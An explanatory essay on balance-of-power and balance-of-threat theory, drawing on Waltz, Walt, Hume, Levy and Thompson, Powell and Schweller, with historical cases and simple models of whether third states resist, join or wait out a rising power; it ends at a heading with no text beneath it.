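# When States and Firms Unite Against a Rising Power

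## Balancing, bandwagoning and the argument that power checks power

Balance-of-power theory concerns what happens when one actor grows steadily stronger than those around it. The actor may have no detailed plan of conquest and simply keep gathering resources that help with almost any aim, such as money, territory, soldiers or technology. Will the others stop it in time? Political scientists and historians have asked this mostly about states, though a version of it also comes up for firms facing a dominant competitor. People who study AI have recently begun to ask it about AI systems.

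A long tradition holds that power checks power. On this view, a rising actor, meaning one whose share of the total power in its setting is growing, alarms its neighbours, and they arm or join forces until they can hold it back. Testing this claim requires defining some terms first.

### The terms

Balancing means acting to offset a stronger or more threatening actor. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, gives an example from the Cold War. The Soviet Union could put more troops into Europe, so the United States made up the difference by spending heavily on technology, above all nuclear weapons. External balancing works mainly through alliances. Two or more actors that ally to stop a rising or leading actor form a counter-coalition, and its members may agree on little else. In the Second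 World War, capitalist Britain and the United States fought beside the communist Soviet Union against Nazi Germany.

Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means siding with the stronger or more threatening actor, from fear or for gain. King Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral when the Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC. Once he saw Hannibal winning, he made a treaty to help Carthage conquer Italy, after which Carthage would send troops to help him subdue the Greek states. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), thought this very imprudent, since the war was a contest for universal empire and the winner would no longer need Philip.

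Buck-passing means leaving others to bear the burden of resisting a threat. Hume accused Britain's allies of something close to it in the wars against France. He said they counted on British forces as their own, expected to fight at British expense, and so refused reasonable terms of peace.

Hegemony is a position so strong that no other actor or likely coalition can resist it. Rome achieved hegemony around the Mediterranean by the second century BC, after subduing its neighbours one at a time.

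### Waltz's argument

The best-known modern form of the argument comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and restated it in a 1988 article, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. It starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of a central authority with a monopoly of legitimate force, not chaos. A state under attack therefore has no police to call. Waltz assumes only that each state wants at least to survive, so each must provide for its own security and has good reason to watch the others.

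A state that begins to amass weapons may want them purely for defence, but its neighbours cannot count on that. The weapons that make the state safer also make its neighbours less safe, a predicament that scholars call the security dilemma. The neighbours respond, and their response persuades the first state that it was right to worry. If that state becomes strong enough to dominate, the others may balance against it both internally, by increasing their own arms, and externally, by pooling their efforts.

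A state can therefore have too much power as well as too little. Weakness may invite an attack, and great strength may provoke other states to unite against it, so Waltz argued that sensible statesmen seek an appropriate amount. He disagreed with Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, who thought statesmen always strive for more power, partly because humans desire it. Waltz argued that states would compete even if each sought only its own safety.

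Each step of the argument depends on what the rising state could do with its strength, not on what it intends, so the argument also applies to an actor with no plan of conquest. By this reasoning, a government that sincerely wants only prosperity, and grows very strong in pursuing it, should meet much the same resistance as one that wants an empire.

Waltz writes that one state's excessive strength "may" prompt the others to combine, but he does not say how soon. He thinks their speed depends on how many great powers there are. When there are only two, each knows that the other is the one to fear and that nobody else will resist it for them. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, dismissed the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among distant people of whom his country knew nothing. President Truman, in a world of two great powers, could not dismiss the invasion of South Korea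 in 1950 in the same way. In Waltz's account, two such powers tend, if anything, to overreact.

When there are several great powers, the danger is diffuse and it is unclear who should deal with it. A clever expansionist can then choose gains that do not frighten the others into acting together. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and later Hitler could each hope that no united opposition would form. Both were wrong, but it took world wars to stop Germany, which occupied much of Europe by 1941. Waltz's own account therefore implies that a rising actor among many others has a fair chance of making some gains before they stop it.

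Writers who argue that power checks power usually cite European history. McCallion lists the Austrian and Spanish Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, and Germany under the Kaiser and Hitler, and observes that alliances eventually broke every one of these bids for dominance. The list is impressive, but it covers only one continent and comes from an author who argues that American pursuit of global dominance is self-defeating for the same reason. It also includes only major bids that failed, so we cannot use it to judge how many smaller gains went through without a fight.

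### Demosthenes and Hume

The reasoning is much older than the theory. In 352 BC, Sparta and Megalopolis, an Arcadian city that Sparta threatened, both sent envoys to ask Athens for support. In his speech *For the Megalopolitans*, the orator Demosthenes told the Athenian assembly that Athens gained from the weakness of its two main rivals, Sparta and Thebes, and should make sure that neither could do harm. He argued that protecting Megalopolis would help however the wider war turned out. If Thebes lost, the Arcadians would still be there to balance Sparta, and if Thebes recovered, it would have lost useful allies to Athens.

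Demosthenes also saw the difficulty with a rival that advances by stages. He warned that if Sparta took Megalopolis, it would next turn on Messene, which Athens had sworn to defend. He challenged his opponents to say what Athens should do then, and asked the assembly whether it would rather begin its resistance at Megalopolis or at Messene. He thought Athens should resist at once, with Megalopolis as an ally, rather than later and in alarm.

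Fiammenghi notes that many scholars regard this speech as the first explicit statement of balance-of-power theory. But Demosthenes was arguing against speakers who wanted Athens to stand with Sparta, its recent ally, or who feared losing Spartan help in recovering the border town of Oropus. If states balanced as naturally as the theory suggests, he would have had less persuading to do.

Hume is the other early writer whom scholars often cite, usually for his remark on ancient Greece that "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it". He compared the habit to ostracism, the Athenian practice of expelling a citizen who had grown too prominent. The Athenians backed Thebes when Sparta was strong, then changed sides as soon as Thebes beat Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC.

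The same essay contains the best counter-example. Hume admits that Rome never met the general coalition that its rapid conquests and open ambition should have provoked. Rhodes and the Achaean League, both famous for their prudence, helped Rome against the kings of Macedon and Syria. Massinissa, a North African king, helped Rome against Carthage, although Hume thinks a simple agreement between Massinissa and Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa. Hume finds only one ruler who understood the danger, Hiero of Syracuse. Although he was Rome's ally, Hiero sent aid to Carthage because he did not want to live next to a power that nobody could oppose.

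Hume believed that balancing was common sense but that rulers often failed to do it, in antiquity and in his own day. Charette (2020), in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, argues that both admirers and critics of modern balance-of-power theory misread him as an early proponent of a universal, scientific law. Her reading fits the text, since Hume would probably not have criticized people at such length for ignoring the balance if he had thought it was a law.

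### What states do and how systems end up

Part of the disagreement over whether history supports the argument comes from conflating two claims, either of which can be true while the other is false. One claim, about behaviour, is that states usually try to balance against a rising power. The other, about outcomes, is that power in the system ends up in some kind of balance and no state achieves hegemony, whatever individual states try to do.

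Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) gives an example with five states. State B is growing, and state A counters it while C, D and E do nothing. Many scholars would say that balancing has not occurred, because most states chose not to balance. Others would say that the balancing mechanism worked, provided that A did enough to restore an approximate balance with B.

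Suppose each of the five states starts with 20 units of power and B rises to 40. If A arms until it also has 40, B faces an equal, even though only one of the other four states has balanced. If instead all four arm only from 20 to 22 and form no alliances, they have all balanced, but B is still nearly twice as strong as any one of them. The first case refutes the claim about behaviour and supports the claim about outcomes, while the second does the reverse.

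A balance in this sense does not require equal forces. An 1823 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica called that idea an absurd misconception. Its better test was whether some other state or confederacy can counteract a state that would otherwise trespass at its pleasure on a weaker neighbour. By this test, 30 or 35 units might be enough for A, but A would also have to be willing to use them. If A arms only to protect its own borders and would not defend C, then C is as exposed as before, even if A and B are balanced.

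Hume's picture of eighteenth-century Europe comes close to the first case, with Britain as A, foremost in every war against France, and its allies relying on British money. He also mentions a way to reach the same outcome without anyone balancing. Hume thought the Habsburg empire of Charles V, scattered across Europe and dependent on its mines, was more likely to decay from its own defects than to overthrow the defences raised against it. An observer who looked only at the result would credit the balance of power with some of the effects of bad finances.

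According to Fiammenghi, Waltz made both claims. In one chapter of *Theory of International Politics*, the balance is an unintended result, which may not be among any government's motives or aims. In another, competition presses states into behaving alike, which sounds much more like a prediction about what each will do. Critics took the second reading, looked for exceptions and found many. The political scientist John Vasquez concluded in 1997 that the research programme built on Waltz was degenerating. Elman and Elman (1997) replied that he had confused the programme with the proposition that balancing is a common foreign policy.

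The reply is fair, but a claim about outcomes alone sets no deadline, so a balance that returns after thirty years of conquest confirms it just as well as one that prevents the conquest. Fiammenghi raises the related worry that some realists expect balancing and others expect a long-lasting hegemony, so any result fits one version of realism or another. Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, instead gave up the claim about outcomes. After reviewing four books on the subject, he wrote in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (2009), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the accumulated arguments and evidence. He thought a weak version could, one that separates the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about the system as a whole. On this view, governments in an anarchic world do have to worry about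 relative power, but this does not guarantee a balance.

The outcome matters most in judging whether others will stop a rising actor in time, and the five-state example gives some ground for optimism, since one determined opponent may be enough. That holds only while some opponent is big enough. Suppose B grows to 90 while A can reach no more than 40 and the others stay at 20. The four together have 100, so if any one of them stays out, B is stronger than the other three combined. The outcome then depends entirely on how the four behave, and habits that did no harm earlier, such as waiting for somebody else to act, become decisive.

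### What the answer depends on

Four features of the rising actor affect whether and when others resist it. One is the kind of power it holds. McCallion recounts how Britain opposed one strong land power after another on the European continent, fearing that a state that dominated the Continent might eventually defeat the Royal Navy and invade. An equally rich state with a small army and an ocean in between would have worried Britain less. Another feature is the amount of power. Fiammenghi argues that extra strength first makes a state safer, then endangers it by provoking opposition, and finally makes it safe again once opposition is hopeless.

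Demosthenes was troubled by speed. He feared that Sparta might grow formidable before Thebes had weakened, and without the Athenians noticing. A slow rise leaves time to respond but may never present an obvious moment for doing so. The intentions that others read into the rising actor also matter. Hume thought that a leading state in Greece made enemies however moderately it used its authority. The political scientist Stephen Walt partly disagrees. He holds that states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. If he is right, a strong actor that looks harmless may get much further than a weaker one that does not.

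## What makes growing power look dangerous

Around 1900 Britain faced two rising powers. The United States already had the larger economy, and in 1895 it had threatened Britain over Venezuela's border. Germany had less industry than the United States but a far stronger army, and it had just begun to build a battle fleet across the North Sea. Britain gave way to the Americans in one dispute after another but resisted Germany, and by 1907 it had settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, its allies against Germany in 1914. Size alone does not explain why Britain treated the two countries so differently.

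The American political scientist Stephen Walt developed balance-of-threat theory to explain choices like this. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argues that states form alliances to balance threats, and that power is only one of the things that make a state threatening.

### Four sources of threat

Walt names four sources of threat: aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived aggressive intentions. Aggregate power means a state's total resources, such as its population, industry, technology and armed forces. A state with a lot of it can do great harm, but it can also protect and reward its friends, so its power may attract allies as well as enemies.

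The coalitions of the two world wars suggest that size alone does not explain which powers others unite against. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the United States joined and Russia dropped out, the three main Allies had 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. If states always joined the weaker side, some of these countries should have stayed out or sided with Germany. The argument is weaker for the second war, since the Soviet Union and the United States entered in 1941 because Germany and Japan attacked them.

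Nearby powers are more threatening because armies lose strength as they travel. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, treats the king next door as an enemy and the king beyond him as a friend. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, adds that water or an intervening great power usually stops two states from attacking each other, unless one finds an ally closer to the other. So in a system of six or seven great powers, each may face only two or three that can hurt it.

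Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty without unacceptable losses. It depends partly on size and distance, but a state that spends its money on a mobile army can have much more of it than an equally rich neighbour that spends on fortresses. Britain had lived with a strong German army for decades, but a German fleet in the North Sea was more alarming because it could threaten the imports that supplied much of Britain's food. In 1912 the German government sought a British promise of neutrality in any European war but would not give up its latest naval expansion, and Britain did not make the promise.

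The fourth source, perceived aggressive intentions, can make even a modest power alarming. The 1979 revolution left Iran's armed forces in disorder, so the country was probably weaker in 1981 than it had been under the Shah, and it was no closer to its Arab neighbours. But its new leaders spoke of exporting their revolution, and in 1981 six Arab monarchies formed the Gulf Cooperation Council. The Iran-Iraq war, which began in 1980, also pushed them together.

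Walt expects an increase in any one of the four sources of threat, with the others unchanged, to make other states more likely to balance, but he does not combine the four into a formula. He says nobody can tell in advance which source will matter most in a given case, only that all four are likely to play some part. This makes the theory flexible but harder to test.

In an earlier article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt gave two reasons why states should usually balance. A state that sides with the dominant power has to trust it to remain benevolent, whereas weaker partners cannot easily dominate a state that joins them. A state also has more influence on the weaker side, which needs its help more.

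If states usually balance against a rising power, aggression creates its own opposition and a bid for hegemony is hard to complete. If they usually bandwagon with it, an early victory brings in allies and makes the next victory easier, although such an empire may also fall apart after a few defeats. Several leaders have started wars partly because they believed that states usually bandwagon. In February 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, told his ambassador in London that Germany had not built its fleet for nothing and that the British would think hard before acting as France's protector. Hitler left the 1938 Munich conference convinced that the British and French leaders were too timid to fight.

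### The Middle East, 1955 to 1979

Walt tested the theory mainly on the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, which was in some ways a harder test than Europe. The region's governments had no long tradition of balance-of-power diplomacy, and many professed the same pan-Arab ideology, which should have drawn them together regardless of who threatened whom. Both superpowers also supplied arms and money. Walt therefore compared balancing and bandwagoning with three other explanations of alliances: shared ideology, foreign aid, and penetration, meaning one state's manipulation of another's politics from inside.

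He counted both signed treaties and informal security cooperation as alliances. He then asked which explanation fitted each government's decision to align. He classed a decision as balancing if the government allied against the state that threatened it most, and as bandwagoning if it allied with that state. Classifying an alliance therefore requires first judging which state was the main threat.

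Walt found that states allied against a threatening power far more often than they sided with it. Those that sided with it were mostly weak and isolated, so they could add little to an opposing coalition and could not count on its help arriving in time. Shared ideology mattered less than threats did, and giving a state aid or manipulating its domestic politics rarely produced an alliance by itself.

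Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser was the most populous Arab state, and its radio stations urged people in neighbouring countries to rise against their kings. When Egypt and Syria merged into the United Arab Republic in February 1958, the monarchies of Iraq and Jordan formed a federation within two weeks. Yemen, much poorer and weaker, instead joined Nasser in a loose union, apparently because its ruler hoped this would protect him from Egyptian subversion. After 1962 Saudi Arabia and Jordan supported the royalists in Yemen's civil war against a republic that Egyptian troops were defending. Then Israel defeated Egypt in June 1967, and within three months Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya had agreed to subsidise Nasser's government. By then he was much less able to threaten them and had stopped trying to overthrow them, so we cannot tell from this example which change mattered more.

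Proximity also strongly influenced which states looked dangerous. Middle Eastern governments mostly sought help from Washington or Moscow against one another, and few chose one superpower because they feared the other. In 1961 Iraq claimed Kuwait, and British troops landed to protect it. An Arab League force that included Egyptian and Saudi soldiers soon replaced them. Nasser and the Saudis distrusted each other, but both were unwilling to let Iraq take over its small, oil-rich neighbour.

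The results may still exaggerate how readily states balance. During the Cold War, almost any government that felt threatened could find a superpower willing to arm it, so even small states could resist. In a region without an outside patron, more of them might have had to submit.

### Reading intentions after the fact

Critics object that scholars usually judge a state's intentions in hindsight. If a coalition formed against a state, scholars can easily find evidence that the state looked aggressive. If no coalition formed, they can just as easily conclude that the state seemed harmless. A theory applied this way can never be proved wrong. The memoirs of Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, illustrate the problem. Grey wrote that Britain had never minded a strong group dominating Europe as long as it promoted stability and peace, and had resisted only when the dominant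 power became aggressive. This closely matches Walt's theory, but Grey published it in 1925, after a war that he had to justify.

Part of Walt's answer is that historians can find out what leaders thought at the time, independently of what they later did. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, for example, regarded China as a fellow Asian country newly free of foreign interference, and did not see it as an urgent threat until the two countries went to war in 1962. China was large, close and well armed throughout, which covers three of the four sources of threat, but Nehru gave more weight to the fourth, its intentions, which he did not see as threatening. The evidence of his views predates India's response and helps explain why it came so late.

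Walt also defended the theory in the 1997 debate in which Elman and Elman replied to Vasquez. He argued that it explains everything balance-of-power theory explains, along with some cases that don't fit the older theory. The most important is the Cold War, in which most of the rich industrial states allied with the stronger superpower, the United States, against the weaker but nearer Soviet Union. Soviet pressure on Turkey and Norway after 1945 helped push both towards the United States.

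The answer defends historical explanation well, but it does not help much with prediction. An observer can measure a rising state's economy, distance and weapons now, but must guess how its neighbours will interpret its aims in ten years.

Contemporaries also disagreed about how much intentions should matter. On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the British Foreign Office, wrote a long memorandum on German policy. He considered whether Germany was deliberately seeking mastery of Europe and the seas or expanding without any clear plan. He thought the answer made little practical difference, because Germany would be as great a menace if it became dominant by drift as if it had planned to. This is close to Waltz's reasoning, and it means that an actor with no hostile plan cannot count on that to reassure others.

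### Armies, fleets and markets

Walt treats offensive capability as a matter of degree. Jack Levy of Rutgers University and William Thompson of Indiana University think the kind of power matters more, especially whether a state is strong on land or at sea. In their view, scholars have mistaken a pattern from European land warfare for a general law.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined about five centuries of great-power alliances to see whether the other great powers allied against the leading sea power as they had against would-be masters of the European continent. This test requires a measure of how concentrated naval power was at different times. Thompson and the political scientist George Modelski had earlier counted the major warships of the leading naval states back to 1494, which shows how large a share the leader held. Levy and Thompson considered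 how often great powers allied against the leader, how large those coalitions were, and how often great powers allied with the leader instead.

In Europe, the great powers often formed coalitions against a potential hegemon. Levy and Thompson (2007) had noted in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that these coalitions formed when a leading land power came close to dominance, not when it was merely the strongest of several. Such coalitions were much rarer in the global maritime system, and they became fewer and smaller as sea power became more concentrated. Alliances with the leading sea power were also more frequent and larger than alliances against it. Levy (2022) repeated the contrast between the European and maritime systems when he described his continuing work on the balance of power.

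In this explanation, governments most want to protect their territory and political institutions. According to Levy and Thompson, large armies are the greatest danger to both. An army can cross a border, occupy land, take resources, depose rulers and impose a new social system. A leading land power spends its money on this kind of force, so its neighbours have good reason to arm, form alliances or do both.

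A leading sea power usually has a small army and little desire to conquer other great powers. It builds a navy mainly to protect and expand its trade. Its rivals may resent poor terms of trade or a lack of access to distant markets, but these grievances are minor compared with the prospect of invasion. Levy and Thompson quote the British writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

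The leading sea power can also support a continental state against a dangerous neighbour and enrich its partners through its trading system, and an ally on the winning side of a war may get a share of the spoils. Some of what it provides, such as safer shipping routes, benefits even countries that contribute nothing. For all these reasons, Levy and Thompson expect great powers to be more likely to ally with a predominant sea power than against it.

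The correlation has other possible explanations. A sea power's lead has often been greatest just after a long war against a land power, as Britain's was in 1815 and America's was in 1945. It still has its wartime allies then, so we would expect it to have many alliances whatever other states thought about navies. Some states may also have disliked the leader's supremacy but seen no hope of matching it. A count of alliances cannot easily distinguish these states from those that were content with the leader's supremacy.

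Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, describes a similar ambiguity in the debate about the United States after the Cold War. Supporters of American primacy say both that other states cannot realistically balance against it and that they have no reason to, because American hegemony is benevolent. Layne doubts that the calm can last and points to what looks like an iron rule of modern history, that hegemons always provoke the other great powers into balancing and lose to them. Levy and Thompson would reply that the rule comes from Europe, where the hegemons had large armies near the other great powers.

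### Britain as the leading sea power

Britain is the standard example of a leading power that avoided a lasting coalition. Paine (2025) says in *By Land or by Sea* that Britain became the world's dominant power by growing rich from trade and industry while the continental states ruined one another in war. Those states had to maintain large armies, either to conquer or to avoid conquest.

But other states did sometimes combine against Britain. During the American War of Independence it fought France, Spain and the Dutch Republic at once, with no major ally of its own. In 1780 Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed the League of Armed Neutrality to protect their merchant ships from British searches and seizures. A second league followed in 1800. According to an article published by the Center for International Maritime Security, its members agreed to escort convoys with joint squadrons and to keep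 10 to 15 ships of the line, the largest warships of the day, cruising in the North Sea. The British took this seriously, partly because the earlier league had kept naval supplies flowing to their enemies. In April 1801 a British fleet attacked the Danes at Copenhagen. Tsar Paul of Russia, the league's sponsor, had been murdered a few days before, and the league soon collapsed.

The neutral states had tolerated British naval strength for decades, but they organised against it when Britain used it to decide what they could sell and to whom. The leagues are exceptions to Levy and Thompson's pattern, but they fit the explanation for it fairly well, since a fleet that blocks trade takes away the benefits that normally lead other states to accept it.

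Crowe made a similar argument in his 1907 memorandum. He thought naval supremacy should, if anything, frighten more countries than supremacy on land, because a naval power is in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast. He would have expected a general coalition against Britain. In his view, Britain avoided one by respecting other nations' independence and keeping its markets open, and he believed a protectionist country with the same navy would have caused more alarm. Crowe was a British official praising British policy, so his account is biased, but he does identify conditions under which other countries might stop tolerating British power.

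### Blagden's objections

In 2011 the British scholar David Blagden challenged the study in a published exchange with Levy and Thompson, suggesting that insularity might be the real cause of the pattern. Britain and the United States are both hard to invade and badly placed to invade others, because armies must cross water to reach or leave them. That may be why other great powers left them alone, and their navies and trade may have had little to do with it.

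Frendem's work gives the objection some support. He argues that continental states usually cannot afford the navy they would need to threaten an offshore power, because they spend so much on defending themselves against each other. France may have feared British sea power a good deal and still had to put its army first. If so, the lack of coalitions against Britain reflects France's other problems, not British harmlessness.

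But Levy and Thompson's leading sea powers include the seventeenth-century Netherlands, which was not an island. In 1672 England and France attacked it together, along with two German bishoprics, so a sea power with a land border did face a coalition. England was itself a rival sea power, though, and Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. When the French army then overran much of the country, Spain and the Habsburg emperor joined the Dutch, and England made peace in 1674. Other states treated France, the leading land power, as the greater danger once it started to win.

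Japan was an island state, but it used a large army to conquer territory in China and Indochina. By the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile had all cut off its trade, including most of its oil. This suggests that the size and use of a state's army affect how dangerous it looks more than whether it is an island, although island states may be less likely to build large armies.

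Blagden's second objection is that the study ignores arms build-ups. A state can resist a leader by building ships as well as by signing treaties. In 1889 Britain adopted a rule that its fleet should at least equal the next two largest combined, because it feared French and Russian construction. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet explicitly designed to make war with Germany too risky for Britain. If we count only alliances, France, Russia and Germany all seem to have accepted British supremacy at sea for long periods when they were spending heavily to reduce it.

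Levy and Thompson can answer that their question was whether states ally against the leader. It is also hard to say which rival a given warship was meant for, since France had to think about Italy and Germany as well as Britain. These points are a fair defence of the finding about alliances, but they leave open whether states accept a leading sea power or resist it by other means. Levy and Thompson say that states respond to a dominant land power by allying, arming or both, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included alliances and arms both on land and at sea.

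The third objection concerns coastal defences, which Blagden regards as a form of balancing. Forts, mines and torpedo boats make a superior fleet less useful, and they cost much less than building a fleet. In the 1880s a group of French naval officers, the Jeune École, argued for meeting British battleships with large numbers of small torpedo craft and with raids on merchant shipping. Blagden is right that such defences are a form of internal balancing, but they protect only the state that builds them. If every continental power had fortified its harbours, the British navy would still have controlled the open sea, and Britain's trade would have continued to grow.

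Given these objections, the study is good evidence that great powers rarely formed coalitions against the leading sea power, but weaker evidence that they did not mind its lead.

### Growing by economic means

An actor that grows through trade, finance or industry should therefore meet less organised resistance than one that grows by conquest, even if it becomes just as strong. In Walt's terms, it has great aggregate power but little offensive capability, and it usually shows few signs of aggressive intent. It may also make others richer, which gives them something to lose by opposing it. The United States is the clearest case. Treistman (2017), in *The Preemptive Paradox*, notes that it came to dominate its region without resistance from the existing great powers. He argues that governments concentrate on established rivals, which can do damage now, rather than on rising states, which are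 still fairly weak.

This tolerance depends on how the actor behaves. Paine warns that the United States could fail if it gives up the methods of a maritime power by putting up trade barriers, threatening its neighbours and undermining global institutions. A country that closes its markets or cuts others off from essential goods may start to look dangerous even if its army doesn't grow.

The evidence also comes from relations among great powers, the states best able to protect themselves. Weaker countries had a different experience of maritime powers. The East India Company came to India to trade, but by 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal and had an army to enforce its wishes. Around 1780 the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore, three of the strongest Indian powers and often enemies, joined forces against it. By then the Company could, and did, buy off or make peace with its opponents one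 at a time.

Economic strength can also become military strength, sometimes with help from states that later regret giving it. Britain helped Japan modernise its economy and armed forces in the late nineteenth century and allied with it in 1902. Japan was then a useful counterweight to Russia in East Asia and posed little danger to British interests. Forty years later the Japanese army captured Singapore, Britain's main naval base in the region.

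## How a single state chooses to resist, join or wait

A government may be sure that a rising state is dangerous and still not know how to respond. When the rising state attacks a neighbour, a third government can help the victim, help the attacker or stand aside. Simple arithmetic shows why standing aside is often tempting, and how little it takes to change that.

### Three states and one war

In this invented example, A, the rising state, has 50 units of power, B has 30 and C has 20. A attacks B, and C has to decide whether to resist A, join it or wait. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power in the fight. The winners take all the losers' units and divide them in proportion to their own power.

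If C waits, A has 50 of the 80 units in the fight and a 62.5 percent chance of winning. C keeps its 20 units whoever wins. If C joins B, each side has 50 units and an even chance of winning. Victory would give C 20 of A's 50 units, for a total of 40, and defeat would leave it with nothing, so its expected total is 20. If C joins A, their side has a 70 percent chance of winning. Victory would give C about 8.6 of B's 30 units, for a total of about 28.6, and defeat would leave it with nothing, so its expected total is again 20.

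The three results are equal because a stronger partner wins more often but leaves C a smaller share of the winnings. Under this rule the two effects cancel exactly, so C's choice depends on how much strength fighting uses up. Suppose that averages 2 units, a tenth of C's strength. Either alliance is then worth 18 units to C, and waiting is worth 20, so C stays out, even though the most likely result is that A ends up with 80 of the 100 units.

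Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, found a similar preference with a different kind of model. His agents spend power either to strengthen others or to damage them, and each wants to be strong while the others are weak. He took three equal agents and ranked the 18 possible patterns of friendship and hostility among them from one agent's point of view. A fight between the other two ranked highest, and patterns in which the other two allied and attacked that agent were among the worst.

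Poulshock chose his settings because they produced the behaviour he was looking for, though he reports that the top and bottom of the ranking stayed much the same under other settings. More important, fighting in his model weakens both sides and nobody absorbs the loser, so a bystander benefits from the war. But if the winner takes over what the loser had, as A does in the example, the bystander may soon face a much stronger neighbour.

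### When the winner may turn on the bystander

So far C has ignored what happens after the war. Suppose that the winner may later turn on C. If that second war followed the same rule as the first, C would have a one-in-five chance of winning all 100 units, so it would still expect 20. To make the threat reduce what C expects, we can assume that a victor who turns on C always wins and takes everything.

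In the first case, A would turn on C half the time, whether or not C had helped it, and B never would. Waiting is now worth 13.75 units to C and joining A only 8, but joining B is still worth 18, so C should help B. C should prefer joining B to waiting whenever the chance that A will turn on it exceeds 16 percent.

Suppose the states' strengths stay the same but the assumptions about their behavior change. B is an old enemy that would turn on C half the time. A also attacks bystanders half the time but spares states that fought for it. Joining A is then worth 18 units to C, waiting 10 and joining B 8, so C should help A, the rising state.

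| C's choice | Chance that A wins | C's units before costs | After the cost of fighting | If C fears only A | If C fears B, and A spares its allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 62.5% | 20 | 20 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Join B | 50% | 20 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Join A | 70% | 20 | 18 | 8 | 18 |

A has 50 units in every column, but C's decision changes with how it expects A and B to treat friends and bystanders. Walt argues that joining a dominant power requires trust, and joining its victim requires trust too. A rising state known for keeping its promises to allies and punishing neutrals may therefore attract support that strength alone would not.

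### Powell's model

The American political scientist Robert Powell analysed this choice with game theory in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). His model has three states, and one decides whether to attack and whom. If it attacks only one of the others, the third can wait, balance by joining the victim, or bandwagon by joining the attacker. Each state acts rationally in its own interest, and no authority enforces promises. The states that survive the war still have to deal with each other, and their relative strength affects what each can get.

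The third state is more likely to win if it joins the stronger side, but it will then be the junior partner of a very strong state. In the example, C would end up with about 29 units to A's 71 if it won with A, and 40 to B's 60 if it won with B.

In Powell's model, states have no general tendency to balance. If joining forces brings no special advantage, the third state tends to wait and avoid the losses of fighting. As that advantage grows, waiting becomes less attractive, and the third state will often side with the attacker. Balancing occurs only under narrower conditions than the usual theory suggests. In a separate article, *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell called the claim that states generally balance, whether against power or against threat, "at best very fragile".

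Two armies fighting together may achieve more than the sum of what each could do alone, which economists would call increasing returns. We can add this to the example by letting each side's chance of winning depend on the square of its strength. If C joins A, their 70 units against B's 30 now win 84.5 percent of the time, and C can expect about 24 units. Waiting and joining B are each still worth 20 before costs, so C now has a reason to join A even if it fears nobody. If it does, the units B can expect fall from about 21 to 15.5.

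The same increasing returns that can produce bandwagoning can also make a counter-coalition worthwhile when the weaker states together clearly outweigh the strongest. Suppose A has 40 units, B 35 and C 25. Joining A is worth about 29.8 units to C, joining B about 28.8, and waiting 25. If there is even a 4 percent chance that A would later turn on its ally, and none that B would, C does better to join B.

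Powell also distinguishes the cost of fighting from the advantage of attacking. In a simple version, winning is worth 1, and a state's expected payoff from war is its chance of winning minus the cost. If the cost goes up for everyone, both alliances become less attractive relative to waiting. Weapons and tactics that favour attack instead make an aggressor more attractive as an ally, though also more dangerous to its neighbours. If attacking troops count for 1.5 times as much as defending troops in the original example, joining A is worth about 22 units to C before costs, and joining B only 16.

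These calculations show which conditions lead to which choice, but we need historical evidence to know how often each condition occurs. They also treat every state as a single actor that cares only about how much power it ends up with.

### Joining for gain

Some states side with a rising state because it can help them get something they want, rather than in response to a threat. The American political scientist Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that Walt had defined bandwagoning in a way that hid most of these cases. In ordinary usage, people climb on a bandwagon because they expect it to win, and Waltz used the word to mean joining the stronger coalition. Walt redefined it as siding with the source of danger, which Schweller thought was closer to capitulation.

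The definition limited Walt's study to states that faced a serious external threat, which affected his results. Schweller was not surprised that most of these states balanced, just as people in a burning house usually run for the exit. We can learn little from their choices about states that nobody is threatening, some of which may see a neighbour's aggression as an opportunity. Schweller thought a harder test would be whether states resist an aggressor that has not yet threatened them.

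Walt mentioned the hope of spoils as a motive, citing Italy's declaration of war on France in 1940 and the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945. But in Schweller's reading, neither case fits a theory in which alliances respond to threats, because Italy was not trying to protect itself from Germany and Stalin was not mainly seeking safety from Japan or the United States.

A state may also join the stronger side for fear of being among the losers, even when neither side is especially threatening. Schweller cites the Italians early in the War of the Spanish Succession, who had no strong attachment to either the French or the Austrian dynasty. They went over to the Austrians after an Austrian army beat the French at Chiari in 1701.

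Part of this dispute is about definitions. Walt reasonably asked how threatened states behave, and Schweller does not show that Walt's answer was wrong. But a rising state needs to know how many others will join it, whatever their reasons, so Schweller's broader definition is more useful to it.

### Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler

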